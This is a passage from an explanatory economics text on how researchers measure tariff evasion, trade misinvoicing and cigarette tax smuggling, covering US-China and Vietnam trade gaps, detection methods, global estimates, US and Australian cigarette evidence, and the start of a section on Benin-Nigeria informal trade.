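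Bibler, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance*, tried to measure the level of evasion, which cannot be determined from the evasion gap. They studied the tariffs that China, the European Union and others imposed on American goods in 2018–19. They used changes in energy costs to estimate how foreign buyers respond when American goods become more expensive, then compared this with the buyers' response to the tariffs. If a 10% tariff reduces purchases only as much as a 5% price increase would, buyers are in effect paying half of the tariff.

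By this measure, compliance fell from 78% to 53% as average tariffs rose from about 6% to 20%. Bibler and colleagues say this implies that evasion rises 3–9% per percentage point of tariff, in line with Fisman and Wei's 3%. But their figure is the change in the unpaid share of the tariff, while Fisman and Wei's is the change in the ratio of the two countries' records. The paid share, which fell by about 2.7% per point, is a fairer comparison and still agrees well with Fisman and Wei's result, although Bibler and colleagues also count legal ways of avoiding tariffs, such as refunds on parts that a factory later exports.

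### The gap between American and Chinese records

The United States used to record more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. This was partly because many Chinese goods travelled through Hong Kong, and China did not count them as exports to America. The American figure was about $72 billion higher when the first trade war began in 2018. By 2024 the Chinese figure was $85 billion higher, according to *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), published on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

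Tariff evasion explains only part of this reversal, because Chinese exporters' incentives to misreport changed at the same time. China had not fully refunded value-added tax on exports, so exporters had a reason to understate them. When it cut the tax and raised the refunds, exporters began to declare more, and some invented exports to claim refunds. Export records were therefore not a reliable baseline for measuring evasion by importers.

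Clark and Wong (2021), in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, separated the effect of new American tariffs from that of changes in Chinese tax by comparing products that faced one, both, or neither. They found that the new tariffs alone shifted the ratio between the two countries' records by about 17%. The average tariff had risen from 3% to 17.5%, and the products facing new tariffs bore much of the increase, so the shift was roughly 1% per percentage point of tariff.

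Clark and Wong attribute $55 billion of an $88 billion shift in the records by 2020 to tariff evasion, $12 billion to Chinese taxes and the rest to other causes. They estimate the lost tariff revenue at $10 billion a year. The $55 billion may be too high, because applying their percentages to the 2020 trade values they list gives closer to $30 billion, and they do not explain the difference.

By 2024, small parcels also made up a large part of the gap. Goods worth less than $800 could enter the United States duty-free. American import statistics left these goods out, but Chinese export statistics included some of them. Liberty Street Economics estimates that these parcels could account for at least $50 billion of the more than $100 billion in missing imports. Avoiding the tariff this way was legal when buyers used the exemption honestly.

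The exemption explains less of the gap for 2025, because the United States ended it for Chinese goods that May. Even so, the gap reached a record $112 billion. ThePrint's *China’s $112 billion cargo gap shows record suspected US tariff evasion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, suggests that as much as a quarter of China's shipments may have escaped the tariffs. It describes sellers who offer to deliver goods for a fixed price per kilogram, tariff included. Such an offer is a strong sign of fraud, because the tariff on finished goods depends on value, not weight. A shell company often acts as the official importer and disappears before investigators arrive.

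The figure of a quarter counts the entire gap as evasion, which the earlier findings do not support. The change in the gap over time is more informative: in logarithms, it rose from about 0.18 in 2024 to at most 0.29 in 2025. Tariffs on Chinese goods rose by well over ten points, so this again suggests a response of around 1% per point or less.

Estimates of lost revenue vary even more. Bloomberg Economics put the loss at about $3.5 billion between February and December 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026) reports that the effective tariff on dutiable Chinese goods was 34% in 2025 and that missing imports grew by $25 billion that year. If the 34% tariff applied to all of that increase, the loss was $8.5 billion. If it applied to all $112 billion of missing imports, the loss was $38 billion.

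### Evasion and legal rerouting

A company can also avoid a tariff on Chinese goods by moving production to another country. This is legal if the work there changes the product enough to give it a new origin. Sending finished Chinese goods through Vietnam and relabelling them as Vietnamese is illegal. Thomson Reuters' *U.S. focus intensifies on illegal transshipment* (2026) draws this distinction between real manufacturing and relabelling or repackaging.

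The evasion gap can miss illegal rerouting completely. If Chinese goods pass through Vietnam and are falsely declared Vietnamese when they enter the United States, China's recorded exports to Vietnam can match Vietnam's recorded imports from China, and Vietnam's recorded exports to the United States can match American imports from Vietnam. Some rerouting does create a discrepancy. Liberty Street Economics found that the United States now records more imports from Vietnam than Vietnam records as exports to the United States, the reverse of the discrepancy with China. This would happen if importers told American customs that goods shipped from China were Vietnamese.

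News reports sometimes compare estimates that measure different things. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’*, compares the White House's estimate of $19–26 billion in tax lost each year to rerouting with the $112 billion gap, which measures the value of goods, and suggests that the true extent of fraud may be greater than the White House thinks. Much illegal rerouting also would not appear in the gap.

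Total trade flows don't show how much rerouting is illegal either. In 2025 the American trade deficit in laptops and tablets fell by $24 billion with China and rose by $21 billion with Southeast Asia. Relabelling could produce the same figures, but Liberty Street Economics points out that Apple, Dell, HP and Lenovo had moved production. China also sold Southeast Asia far more of the processors, memory chips and displays that laptop and tablet factories need.

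Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025), in *Exports in Disguise?*, used records of individual shipments to separate rerouted Chinese goods from goods made in Vietnam. They looked for products with the same detailed code that entered Vietnam from China and left for the United States within the same three months. If a province imports $6 million of one kind of chair from China and exports $10 million of it to the United States, they count $6 million as rerouted. They do not count finished chairs that a factory makes from imported Chinese parts, because the parts have a different product code.

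The estimate depends heavily on how broadly Iyoha and colleagues match imports with exports. For 2021, they put rerouting at 16.5% of Vietnam's exports to the United States when matching across the whole country, 6.5% within provinces and 1.7% within single firms. The countrywide figure is probably too high, because the importer and the exporter may be unrelated. Matching within firms misses rerouting by companies that work together, so they prefer the provincial figure. Even that can include legitimate trade, such as when a province's residents buy Chinese chairs and its factories export chairs they made themselves.

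In a later version of their paper, Iyoha and colleagues attribute only 8.8% of the $52.8 billion growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021 to rerouting. Work done in Vietnam accounts for 39.8%, and imported materials and parts for the rest. The tariffs did increase rerouting, mostly through newly founded firms, and Chinese- and Hong Kong-owned firms accounted for more than half of the increase.

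The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of rerouting and related trade, ranging from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, and acknowledges that some of the shift in trade is legitimate. The lowest estimate, from Goldman Sachs, uses the narrowest definition. Differences in definition probably explain much of the range, since Iyoha and colleagues' estimates for Vietnam differ almost tenfold depending on how they match shipments.

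## Detecting value moved through false invoices

Rerouted chairs and underpriced cameras pass through customs in plain view. The trader only has to hide a false figure or label on a document, which costs much less than hiding a container. The fraud is also harder to detect, because an officer who opens the container finds legal goods that may match their description. To prove fraud, the officer has to show that the price is wrong. Bhagwati found that Turkish importers' understatements were concentrated in manufactures, especially machinery, which factories often make to order.

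Some kinds of leakage also require goods to pass through customs. Where a government rations foreign currency, an invoice entitles an importer to buy dollars at the official price. An importer who overstates the invoice can buy more dollars than the goods cost. A smuggler who avoids customs can't do this because he has no invoice to show the bank.

### Four forms and their motives

A trader can misstate either imports or exports, and can declare either too much or too little.

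| Declaration | Main motives |
|---|---|
| Import too low | Pay less tariff, or fit more goods under a licence with a limit in dollars |
| Import too high | Obtain cheap dollars, move money abroad, or reduce taxable profit |
| Export too low | Keep earnings abroad, sell dollars on the street, or evade an export tax or ban |
| Export too high | Collect subsidies and tax refunds, or bring criminal money home as export earnings |

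*Trade Misinvoicing* (Nitsch, 2016) gives examples of all four. When Turkey began to subsidise manufactured exports in the early 1980s, exporters responded by inflating their invoices or declaring shipments that never took place. Merih Celâsun and Dani Rodrik concluded that a significant part of Turkey's export growth after 1980 was fictitious.

A single false declaration can produce two of the forms at once. Madagascar exempts fertiliser, books and some cereals from tariffs and value-added tax, and its recorded imports of these goods greatly exceed the exports its trading partners record. Importers were declaring taxed goods as exempt, so the records understated imports of taxed goods and overstated imports of exempt ones. Nitsch cites an estimate that customs fraud cost Madagascar at least 30% of its non-oil customs revenue in 2014, and that false labels caused slightly less than half of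 the loss.

### When two gaps pull in opposite directions

An importer who must pay a tariff and can also sell dollars on the street has a reason to understate the invoice, which lowers the duty, and a reason to overstate it, which secures more dollars at the official price. Suppose the tariff is 20%, the official price of a dollar is 100 in local money, and the street price is 150, a parallel premium of 50%. Adding one false dollar to the invoice costs the importer 100 at the bank and 20 in duty. The supplier or a middleman hands the extra dollar back, and the importer sells it for 150. Each false dollar yields a profit of 30, so the importer overstates the invoice.

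If the tariff is instead 50% and the premium only 20%, taking one dollar off the invoice saves the importer 50 in duty. The importer still owes the supplier that dollar and has to buy it on the street for 120 instead of at the bank for 100. The profit is again 30, but this time it comes from understating the invoice.

If t is the tariff and π the black-market premium, both as fractions, an importer gains π − t for each dollar added to the invoice value and t − π for each dollar removed. Each misstated dollar also costs c, including expected fines, so accurate invoicing is most profitable when the tariff and the premium differ by less than c. With a 20% tariff and a c of 0.10, this holds for any premium between 10% and 30%.

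A tax on profits makes overstating imports more attractive. Suppose there is no premium, the tariff is 20%, and the government taxes profits at 25%. Overstating an import by 100 moves 100 into the importer's account abroad and costs 20 in duty. But it reduces taxable profit by 120, which saves 30 in tax.

A country usually has one black-market premium on foreign currency but many tariffs, so we would expect its importers to overstate the value of lightly taxed goods and understate the value of heavily taxed ones. A Nigerian customs official described this pattern at a World Customs Organization conference, according to the organization's summary (WCO 2018).

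Over-invoicing and under-invoicing can cancel out in a country's totals. Suppose the premium is 50% and importers bring in $100 million of machinery with a 20% tariff and $100 million of clothing with an 80% tariff. They declare the machinery at $120 million and the clothing at $80 million. Total declared imports are $200 million, which matches what the exporting countries recorded, so the overall evasion gap is zero. But the gap is −0.18 for machinery and 0.22 for clothing.

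The currency motive is easier to see in exports, because exporters seldom face taxes or subsidies large enough to offset it. Bhagwati compared the 1966 records of 28 developing countries with those of richer trading partners. Even after allowing 10% for freight and insurance, the partners recorded more imports from 20 of the countries than those countries had recorded as exports. Tariffs discourage overstating imports, and only seven of the countries recorded imports more than 10% above their partners' recorded exports. Buehn and Eichler (2011) later tested both motives across many countries. According to *Illicit Financial Flows via Trade Mis-invoicing* (2018), a WCO study report, they found that discrepancies responded to black-market premiums and trade taxes in the directions this reasoning predicts. The evidence for income taxes was weaker.

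### Three ways to look for a false invoice

Investigators can compare a customs declaration with the trading partner's declaration, with the bank payment, or with a normal price for the goods. The last method, called a *price filter*, flags any shipment whose declared price per unit falls outside a chosen range. The table shows which comparisons would expose four real cases from the WCO report.

| Case | Partner's declaration | Bank payment | Price filter |
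|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras: the importer understates the value but pays the true price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors: the importer overstates the value and pays a middleman, who returns the excess | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen pork: importer and exporter both overstate the value, but the payment is correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steel: importer and exporter both overstate the value, and the payment matches the false invoice | No | No | Yes |

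In the steel case, the importer owned the exporter, which was a shell company. The importer overpaid it, then withdrew the excess at home through hundreds of small cash-machine transactions. The price was the only thing wrong in the documents, which all agreed with one another.

The price filter catches all four because each trader lied about the price. An importer who ships 1,000 cameras and declares 700 at the correct price would pass the filter, though the missing 300 might appear in the exporter's records. Filters also flag honest trade, since two products with the same code can differ in quality and prices change over time. The width of the normal range is partly arbitrary. If investigators calculate the range from past declarations, widespread fraud can distort it, so UNCTAD (2021), the United Nations trade and development body, recommends using free-market prices where possible.

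Partner records can't reveal a lie that both traders tell. They also do not show which side lied or why.

Records of individual transactions would remove much of the uncertainty, but researchers can rarely get them, and matching a shipment's two declarations requires data from both countries. Customs services have better access to such records. Korea's customs service has had the authority to investigate trade-related currency transactions since 1999, and it begins cases by matching declarations with payments. In 2013 Korea also made it a crime to falsify the price of traded goods even when no tax is at stake. Matching declarations with payments would miss the semiconductor and steel cases, because the payments in those cases matched the false invoices.

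When researchers applied partner records and price filters to the same trade, the two methods produced very different totals. They flagged largely the same goods as suspicious in South African imports from 2010 to 2015, but not in American trade in 2016. The WCO report concludes that the results can help customs services compare risks but do not reliably measure the amount of fraud.

### The worldwide totals

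The best-known global figure comes from Global Financial Integrity, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. Its *Trade Integrity* (2024) puts misinvoicing at $1.6 trillion a year and developing countries' lost revenue at about 18% of that. According to Financial Nigeria's *New report identifies $1.6 trillion in trade misinvoicing*, the figure is for 2018 and covers the trade of 134 developing countries, with $835 billion of it in trade with 36 advanced economies.

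Global Financial Integrity's newer regional figures are larger still. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* gives about $1.69 trillion for that region in 2022. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026) gives $473.2 billion for the same year, mostly from Latin America. Adding the two figures would probably count some discrepancies twice, since trade between Brazil and China, for example, belongs to both regions.

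To produce these figures, analysts compare the records of each pair of countries by six-digit product and year. They subtract estimated freight and insurance from the import value, usually discard records that have no counterpart, and add up the remaining gaps. The companion report on Europe, *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026), defines each gap as an absolute difference, so an excess of $20 million and a shortfall of $20 million add up to $40 million. This solves the problem of the machinery and the clothing, but it also stops honest errors from cancelling out.

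United Nations bodies have focused on Africa and on individual countries. UNCTAD estimated in 2020 that Africa loses $88.6 billion a year through illicit financial flows, which include theft and tax evasion as well as false invoicing, MyJoyOnline reported. Nearly half came from exports of commodities such as gold. UNCTAD now helps governments make their own estimates. Its *Illicit financial flows* puts these at 5–30% of official goods trade in many of the African pilot countries.

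Namibia has the newest of these estimates. In 2026 its cabinet approved a figure of N$16.7 billion a year for 2021–22, about 9% of national income. A group of 14 agencies had calculated it from partner records (The Brief, 2026). The Namibian's *Money leaks* reported a much smaller tax loss of about N$2.7 billion over the assessment period.

Estimates of trade misinvoicing in Ghana differ widely. Global Financial Integrity put it at $54.1 billion for 2013–2022, nearly 28% of the country's trade, according to MyJoyOnline. UNCTAD's *Joint Measurement and Policy Workshop on Illicit Financial Flows* (2025) reports preliminary figures from Ghana's own team of $147.2 billion for exports and $145.6 billion for imports over 2013–2023. Together, these are about five times as much per year. Global Financial Integrity's figures imply total trade of about $193 billion over ten years, so the team's $293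 billion over eleven years would exceed all of Ghana's trade. Global Financial Integrity's trade total may leave out records that it could not match, but the team's figure is still implausible, and the team itself named data quality as its main difficulty.

### The objections and the replies

Freight is the simplest source of false gaps, because import values usually include it. Nitsch objects to correcting every product by the same percentage. Suppose freight adds 2% to the value of phones and 18% to the value of cement, and a researcher assumes 10% for both. For every $100 of exports, the adjusted import value is $92.70 for phones and $107.30 for cement. Adding the absolute differences produces a gap of more than 7% of trade, even if every invoice is accurate. Global Financial Integrity now uses a model of freight costs. *Measuring illicit financial flows*, a working paper from the United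 Nations University, estimates these costs product by product and presents its totals as an upper bound.

Ports that forward goods elsewhere cause larger errors. In an example from Nitsch, a developing country ships a container to Antwerp and records an export to Belgium, but the goods are sold in France, which records an import from the developing country. Belgium appears to have received too little and France too much. These errors cancel in the exporter's total trade but not in a country-by-country comparison. A researcher who looks only for signs of money leaving would count the French record as understated exports. Discarding records without a counterpart removes the error if the exporter ships no other goods of that kind to either country. Otherwise, any matched records that remain still contain the error. The same filter would usually discard an entirely invented export, one of the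 frauds documented in the WCO report.

Timing and classification add more noise, and none of it cancels out when absolute differences are added up. If honest discrepancies were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 25%, the average absolute gap would be 20% of trade. Global Financial Integrity found an average of 20.6% for the Western Hemisphere. A gap that large can therefore arise without fraud, though this doesn't prove that the gaps there are honest, because nobody knows how large honest discrepancies are.

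The gaps are also similar across very different economies, which makes them look more like a product of the method than of incentives to falsify invoices. Argentina had strict currency controls for much of the decade, which should have encouraged false invoices, while Mexicans could buy dollars freely. Yet the gap was 24.3% of trade in Argentina and 27% in Mexico. In Trinidad and Tobago, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay, it was between 22% and 25%.

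Earlier estimates changed greatly with the method. Global Financial Integrity switched from comparing a country's trade with the whole world to comparing it partner by partner, and corrected for goods passing through Hong Kong. These changes raised its estimate of misinvoicing in 2009 from $7 billion to $123 billion for Russia and lowered it from $295 billion to $99 billion for China. In *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?*, the organisation replied that its amendments had made no material difference. The worldwide total may have changed little, because increases for Russia, India and others offset the fall for China, but it can't be very reliable if its largest parts move this much.

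Global Financial Integrity also argues that large gaps lasting ten years strongly indicate misinvoicing, and that its totals are probably too low because they omit services and cash smuggling. But freight costs and trade through Antwerp also persist from year to year, so they can create lasting gaps without fraud. Nitsch points out that an estimate that omits some fraud can still be too high if it counts honest discrepancies as fraud. The report on Asia more cautiously describes the gaps as indicators of risk, not precise measurements of criminal proceeds.

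tralac's *Illicit flows and trade misinvoicing* argues that trading partners' records are not clear evidence of misinvoicing and that nobody can calculate a meaningful global total. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, replies that governments could fix much of the problem by making hubs such as Switzerland and the Netherlands report the goods that pass through them and giving researchers anonymised records of individual transactions. This is a good argument for collecting better data, but it does not make totals calculated from existing data reliable.

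### What the records of one country or product can show

Nitsch recommends studying a few countries and products closely. A discrepancy is better evidence of false invoicing when it appears where traders would profit from a particular lie. Madagascar's surplus of tax-exempt fertiliser and books is such a case, since freight costs alone would not explain why the surplus appears in exempt goods. Fisman and Wei apply the same logic to hundreds of products by comparing Chinese tax rates.

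Another test is whether reported trade changes when the incentive to falsify invoices changes. Indian exporters of artificial silk overstated their sales because exports earned them valuable import rights. India largely removed this reward when it devalued the rupee in June 1966. Bhagwati suggests that exports then appeared to perform worse than they really did, because exporters were exaggerating less.

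Zambia's pilot study shows that results can mislead even at this level of detail. It flagged fuel imports as overstated and copper exports as understated. But its figures did not yet account for freight, which makes imports look overstated, and fuel travels a long way to reach landlocked Zambia. The copper records may also include metal from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. The results justify inspecting the invoices but do not yet support an estimate of stolen money.

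Namibia can now make such inspections more easily because its central bank runs a system that links customs declarations to payments through commercial banks. When a product looks suspicious, officials can search for shipments where the declaration and the payment don't match.

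## Testing the estimates on cigarette taxes

False invoices are hard to prove because many goods have no single correct price, but this is mostly not a problem with cigarettes. A pack of twenty is much the same product everywhere, and the law sets the exact tax on it. Most American states also require a stamp on each pack, which shows whether someone paid the tax and to which government. Neighbouring states often charge very different rates, so researchers have dozens of borders to compare. Cigarettes are also cheap to move. *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988) cites a tobacco company official who put the average transport cost in 1984 at 0.6 cents a pack.

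### Shopping, resale and bootlegging

*Tax avoidance* means legally reducing a tax bill. *Bootlegging* means bringing in cigarettes to sell without paying the local tax. Whether shopping across a border is legal depends on state law. Some states let smokers bring home cigarettes from a neighbouring state for their own use, but in Michigan it is illegal to possess even one such cigarette, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. Researchers can rarely tell whether a buyer stayed within the legal limit, so many of their estimates combine avoidance with evasion.

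Distance matters most to people who buy for themselves. Suppose a pack is $2 cheaper across the border and the round trip costs $30 in fuel and time. Someone who buys a carton of ten packs loses $10, while someone who buys 500 packs to resell gains $970. Chiou and Muehlegger estimate that a smoker near a border would travel only about 1.3 miles to buy a single pack in a lower-tax area.

Organised bootleggers move so many packs that distance adds little to the cost of each one. They can buy in the state with the lowest tax, even if it is several states away. Bootlegging should therefore depend on the tax gap between the home state and the lowest-tax state, while legal cross-border shopping should depend on the neighbouring state's tax and the distance to its border.

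### A van-load from North Carolina to New York

In July 2026 the state tax on a pack of cigarettes was $0.45 in North Carolina and $5.35 in New York (Tax Foundation, 2026). New York City adds $1.50 (Federation of Tax Administrators, *State Excise Tax Rates on Cigarettes*, 2026). The tax gap with North Carolina is therefore $6.40 a pack in the city and $4.90 in the rest of the state, or $64,000 and $49,000 on a van-load of 10,000 packs.

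The bootlegger has to share this money. Suppose a pack costs $7 in North Carolina, and a New York City shopkeeper pays $10.20 for an untaxed pack instead of $13.40 for a fully taxed one. A load of 10,000 packs costs $70,000 and sells for $102,000. If the van, the driver and counterfeit stamps cost another $5,000, a successful trip earns $27,000.

The penalties can be much larger than this profit. Federal law allows up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 for trafficking more than 10,000 cigarettes without the required state stamp, and this van carries 200,000. New York can also impose a civil penalty of up to $600 on each carton after the first five, or up to $597,000 for this load.

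If the only penalty were losing the load, a bootlegging trip would be profitable on average at any detection probability below 26%. With a $250,000 fine, the limit falls to 7.7%, and with the full civil penalty of $597,000, it falls to 3.9%. But *Interstate Cigarette Bootlegging* (Thursby and Thursby, 1994) found that the value of cigarettes confiscated between 1979 and 1984 was less than 0.1% of the estimated value smuggled. At a detection probability of 0.1%, the risk of losing the load and paying the full civil penalty costs the bootlegger an average of only $700 a trip. Fines and prison together would have to be as bad as losing almost $27 million to make the trip unprofitable.

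That detection rate is old and depends on an uncertain estimate of the amount smuggled. Police who stop one van may also uncover earlier trips. Still, the rate helps explain why bootlegging can continue despite penalties that seem ruinous. A smaller operator can stay below the federal threshold. Someone driving 500 packs into New York City could save $3,200 in tax, though selling them in the city would still break state and city law.

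### Bootlegging in the sales records

Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of bootlegging in legal cigarette sales per person in 29 states from 1975 to 1982. They used the average price in neighbouring states to account for cross-border shopping. To account for organised smuggling, they used the difference between each state's tax and that of North Carolina, the main source of bootlegged cigarettes. They found that the tax difference had a statistically significant effect on sales, but neighbouring states' prices did not.

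Jensen and colleagues conclude that commercial smuggling was pervasive, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. The gap's effect on legal sales was significant only at the 10% level in one of their two versions. It was also positive, meaning that legal sales were higher where the gap was larger, with price and other factors held constant. They argue that the sign could go either way because the equation omits enforcement and other influences on smuggling. If so, the result cannot show how much smuggling there was. They also found that shop prices were usually too high for every seller to be evading the tax, which fits their theory that some firms hide untaxed cigarettes among taxed ones while others stay honest.

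The Contraband Cigarette Act of 1978 had meanwhile made bootlegging a federal crime, originally for loads of more than 60,000 cigarettes, or 3,000 packs. Kleine (1985), in a report for a federal advisory commission, credited the law with most of the fall in smuggling. State and local governments lost about 10% of their cigarette tax revenue to evasion in 1975 but 5.4% in 1983.

Thursby and Thursby reached the opposite conclusion. They used sales from 39 states and the District of Columbia between 1972 and 1990 to estimate how many cigarettes people would buy at each state's prices and incomes. They then estimated what share of those cigarettes came from bootleggers, letting the share vary with the difference between each state's tax and North Carolina's. One version of the model made the law's effect follow a smooth curve over time, and the other let it differ freely from year to year. The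 table gives the average percentage of cigarettes smuggled, with the law and in a simulation without it.

| Year | Smooth effect: with law | Smooth effect: without law | Yearly effect: with law | Yearly effect: without law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1978 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1979 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1981 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1985 | 6.8 | 5.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
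| 1990 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 7.3 | −1.2 |

In both versions, smuggling was falling before the law and rose just after it. Thursby and Thursby attribute the long decline to inflation, which shrank the tax gaps. In 1990 prices, the average state tax fell from 31 cents a pack in 1972 to 17 cents in 1981. They suggest that the law backfired because states cut their own enforcement once a federal agency got involved. The agency had police but no tax auditors, and the federal government began trying to cut its funding in 1980. Thursby and Thursby estimate the resulting loss of state revenue between 1979 and 1990 at $828 million in one version and $1.1 billion in the other.

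This explanation is plausible, and Kleine also reported that many states had cut enforcement. But the law took effect in every state at once, leaving no states without it for comparison, so the model can't separate the law's effect from that of any other change after 1978 that affected high-tax states more. The yearly version of the model also produces negative smuggling in some years, which is impossible, and associates tougher state penalties with more smuggling. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that the law caused the decline than for the claim that it made smuggling worse. The published version, *Interstate Cigarette Bootlegging* (Thursby and Thursby, 2000), keeps the conclusion about the law and puts commercial smuggling at 3–4% of all cigarettes sold in the 1970s.

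### Distance and discarded packs

Lovenheim (2008), in *How Far to the Border?*, used a national survey of smoking to study individual shoppers. On average, a higher price in a smoker's home state had no detectable effect on how much they smoked, but the effect varied with the distance to a cheaper state. In estimates that removed the incentive to cross the border, higher prices did reduce smoking, though less than proportionally. Between 13% and 25% of consumers bought cigarettes in border localities.

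The survey did not record where people bought their cigarettes, so Lovenheim inferred this from how their smoking varied with prices and distance. Chiou and Muehlegger directly estimated where smokers chose to buy and found that only 4% bought out of state. Both methods can miss bootlegged packs that ordinary shops sell with counterfeit stamps, because buyers usually do not know the packs are smuggled.

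Discarded packs provide better evidence. In July 2007, researchers collected about 1,000 littered packs from 100 Chicago neighbourhoods and nearby areas. Merriman (2010), in *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance*, reports that three-quarters of the packs found in Chicago had no Chicago stamp. State and local taxes were $4.05 a pack in the city and $1.37 outside the surrounding county. This $2.68 gap reduced the chance of finding a Chicago stamp by almost 60%. Each extra mile from the Indiana border raised that chance by about 1%.

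Merriman acknowledges in Newswise's *Litter Study Shows Chicago Misses 75 Percent of Cigarette Taxes* that people who litter may also be more willing to evade taxes. A separate check of packs that smokers had thrown away properly suggested that the littered packs were representative. However, a missing Chicago stamp does not show whether a commuter, a bargain hunter or a smuggler brought the pack into the city.

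Wang, Merriman and Chaloupka (2016), in *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Noncompliance*, extended the method to 132 communities in 38 states. On average, 21% of the packs in a community had no stamp or one from a place with a lower tax, far above the 3.6–5% estimated for the whole country from surveys of smokers. Smokers may under-report cross-border purchases, and surveys generally miss bootlegged packs.

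Wang and colleagues used distance to separate shoppers from traffickers. Of 303 packs that had escaped the local tax, 255 (84%) had no stamp or came from more than 50 miles away, a distance that makes a shopping trip unlikely. But 183 of these had no stamp, so how far they had travelled is unknown. Some may have come from a nearby Native American reservation, where shops can sell cigarettes free of state tax, or from states that do not use stamps, such as North Carolina. Of the 120 packs with a readable stamp from a lower-tax place, 72 (60%) had come more than 50 miles. Travellers probably carried some of those, so even 60% is an uncertain measure of trafficking.

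Each method therefore measures a different mixture of legal and illegal purchases.

| Method | What it detects | What it cannot separate or see |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales and the gap with North Carolina | Long-distance bootlegging | Effects of enforcement and other changes in high-tax states |
| Surveys of smokers | Shopping across borders | Bootlegged packs sold in ordinary shops |
| Discarded packs | Where someone paid the tax | Shoppers, travellers and bootleggers |
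| Estimated smoking minus taxed sales | All untaxed cigarettes together | Legal and illegal purchases, and errors in the smoking estimate |

The Mackinac Center uses the last of these methods, and its model then divides the difference into casual and commercial smuggling.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a $1 higher tax raised the share of untaxed packs by about eight percentage points. Even with this leakage, they estimate that a further increase would still raise revenue in almost every community. The exceptions are high-tax places where most people live very close to an area where cigarettes are much cheaper.

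### Australia's illegal market

Australia shows what can happen at a much higher tax. It charges the same duty nationwide, so smokers cannot drive to a cheaper state, and almost all untaxed tobacco must be smuggled from abroad or grown illegally. The government raised the duty by 12.5% a year between 2013 and 2020, on top of regular indexation. By early 2025 it was about A$1.40 a cigarette, or A$28 on a pack of twenty. A legal pack often cost A$40 or more, and an illegal one A$15–20.

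Revenue from the duty peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20. The March 2025 federal budget forecast only A$7.4 billion for 2024–25, even though the duty on each cigarette had risen by more than 40% since the peak. Taxed sales must therefore have fallen by roughly two-thirds. Daily smoking fell much less, from 11% of people aged 14 and over in 2019 to 8.3% in 2022–23, according to the official household survey.

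Estimates of the illegal share depend on who made them and when. For the mid-2010s, the Australian Taxation Office put the lost duty at about 6% of what was due, while the consultancy KPMG, working for tobacco companies, put the illegal share of consumption at about 14%. The companies oppose higher duties, so they benefit from large estimates. But for 2024, FTI Consulting, also working for tobacco companies, estimated an illegal share of 39%, while the federal Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner put it at 50–60% for 2024–25. Industry funding can't explain why the official figure is now higher, though the periods and methods differ.

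The high duty is the most obvious cause, because it creates a large price gap. Ignoring fines, a smuggler who spends A$3 on buying, shipping and hiding each pack and sells it to a shop for A$10 would still break even if customs seized 70% of the packs. However, the 12.5% annual increases ended in 2020, and the illegal market seems to have grown fastest after that. This timing does not rule out the tax as a cause, because smuggling networks take time to build and rising living costs may have made cheap cigarettes more attractive.

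Weak enforcement probably let the market spread into ordinary shops. Victoria, for example, had no licensing scheme for tobacco sellers until 2025, so it could not revoke the licence of a shop that sold illegal cigarettes. The vaping rules may have added to the problem. Australia banned imports of disposable vapes in January 2024 and restricted all vape sales to pharmacies that July, which gave illegal tobacco sellers a second product. But illegal tobacco sales were already growing quickly, so these rules cannot have started the boom.

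These explanations are compatible, since smugglers' potential profit depends on the duty and their risk depends on enforcement. A modest tax cut by itself would probably do little to reduce smuggling. Even halving the duty would leave a legal pack at about A$25, well above the illegal price, and the government would collect less from everyone who still buys legally.

### The health case for high taxes

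A cigarette tax can lose revenue to smugglers and still improve health. Suppose a tax increase cuts smoking from 100 taxed packs to 90 packs, 20 of them untaxed. Legal sales fall by 30 packs, which exaggerates the health benefit, but people still smoke 10 fewer. *Using Littered Pack Data to Estimate Cigarette Tax Avoidance in NYC* (Chernick and Merriman, 2013) reports that after a state tax increase in 2008, the share of littered packs in New York City with no tax stamp rose from 15% to 24%, but smoking also fell.

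Higher cigarette taxes probably benefit young people most. The CDC's *STATE System Excise Tax Fact Sheet* describes them as especially effective at discouraging young people from smoking before they become addicted. The taxes protect teenagers less where they can easily buy cheap illegal packs. Similarly, Lovenheim found that state taxes did little to reduce smoking among adults who could easily reach a state with cheaper cigarettes.

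Raising the tax in the cheapest states would discourage smoking there and narrow the price gaps between states. A higher federal tax would raise prices everywhere without widening those gaps. Thursby and Thursby nevertheless found that the smuggled share rose with the federal tax, perhaps because honest sellers lost more business than smugglers did. Their data include only one federal increase, in 1983, so their finding is weak evidence against using the federal tax to reduce smoking.

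## Tracing smuggling through a neighbouring country: Benin and Nigeria

A sack of rice, unlike a cigarette pack, has no tax stamp, and neither country's customs service records it when a trader takes it across a border by a back road. Much of the trade between Benin and its far larger eastern neighbour, Nigeria, happens this way. Officially, Nigeria bought only about 6% of Benin's exports in 2015–17. Golub and Mbaye (2023), in *The Critical Role of Informal Trading with Nigeria*, estimate that Benin's unofficial trade is perhaps twice as large as its official trade.

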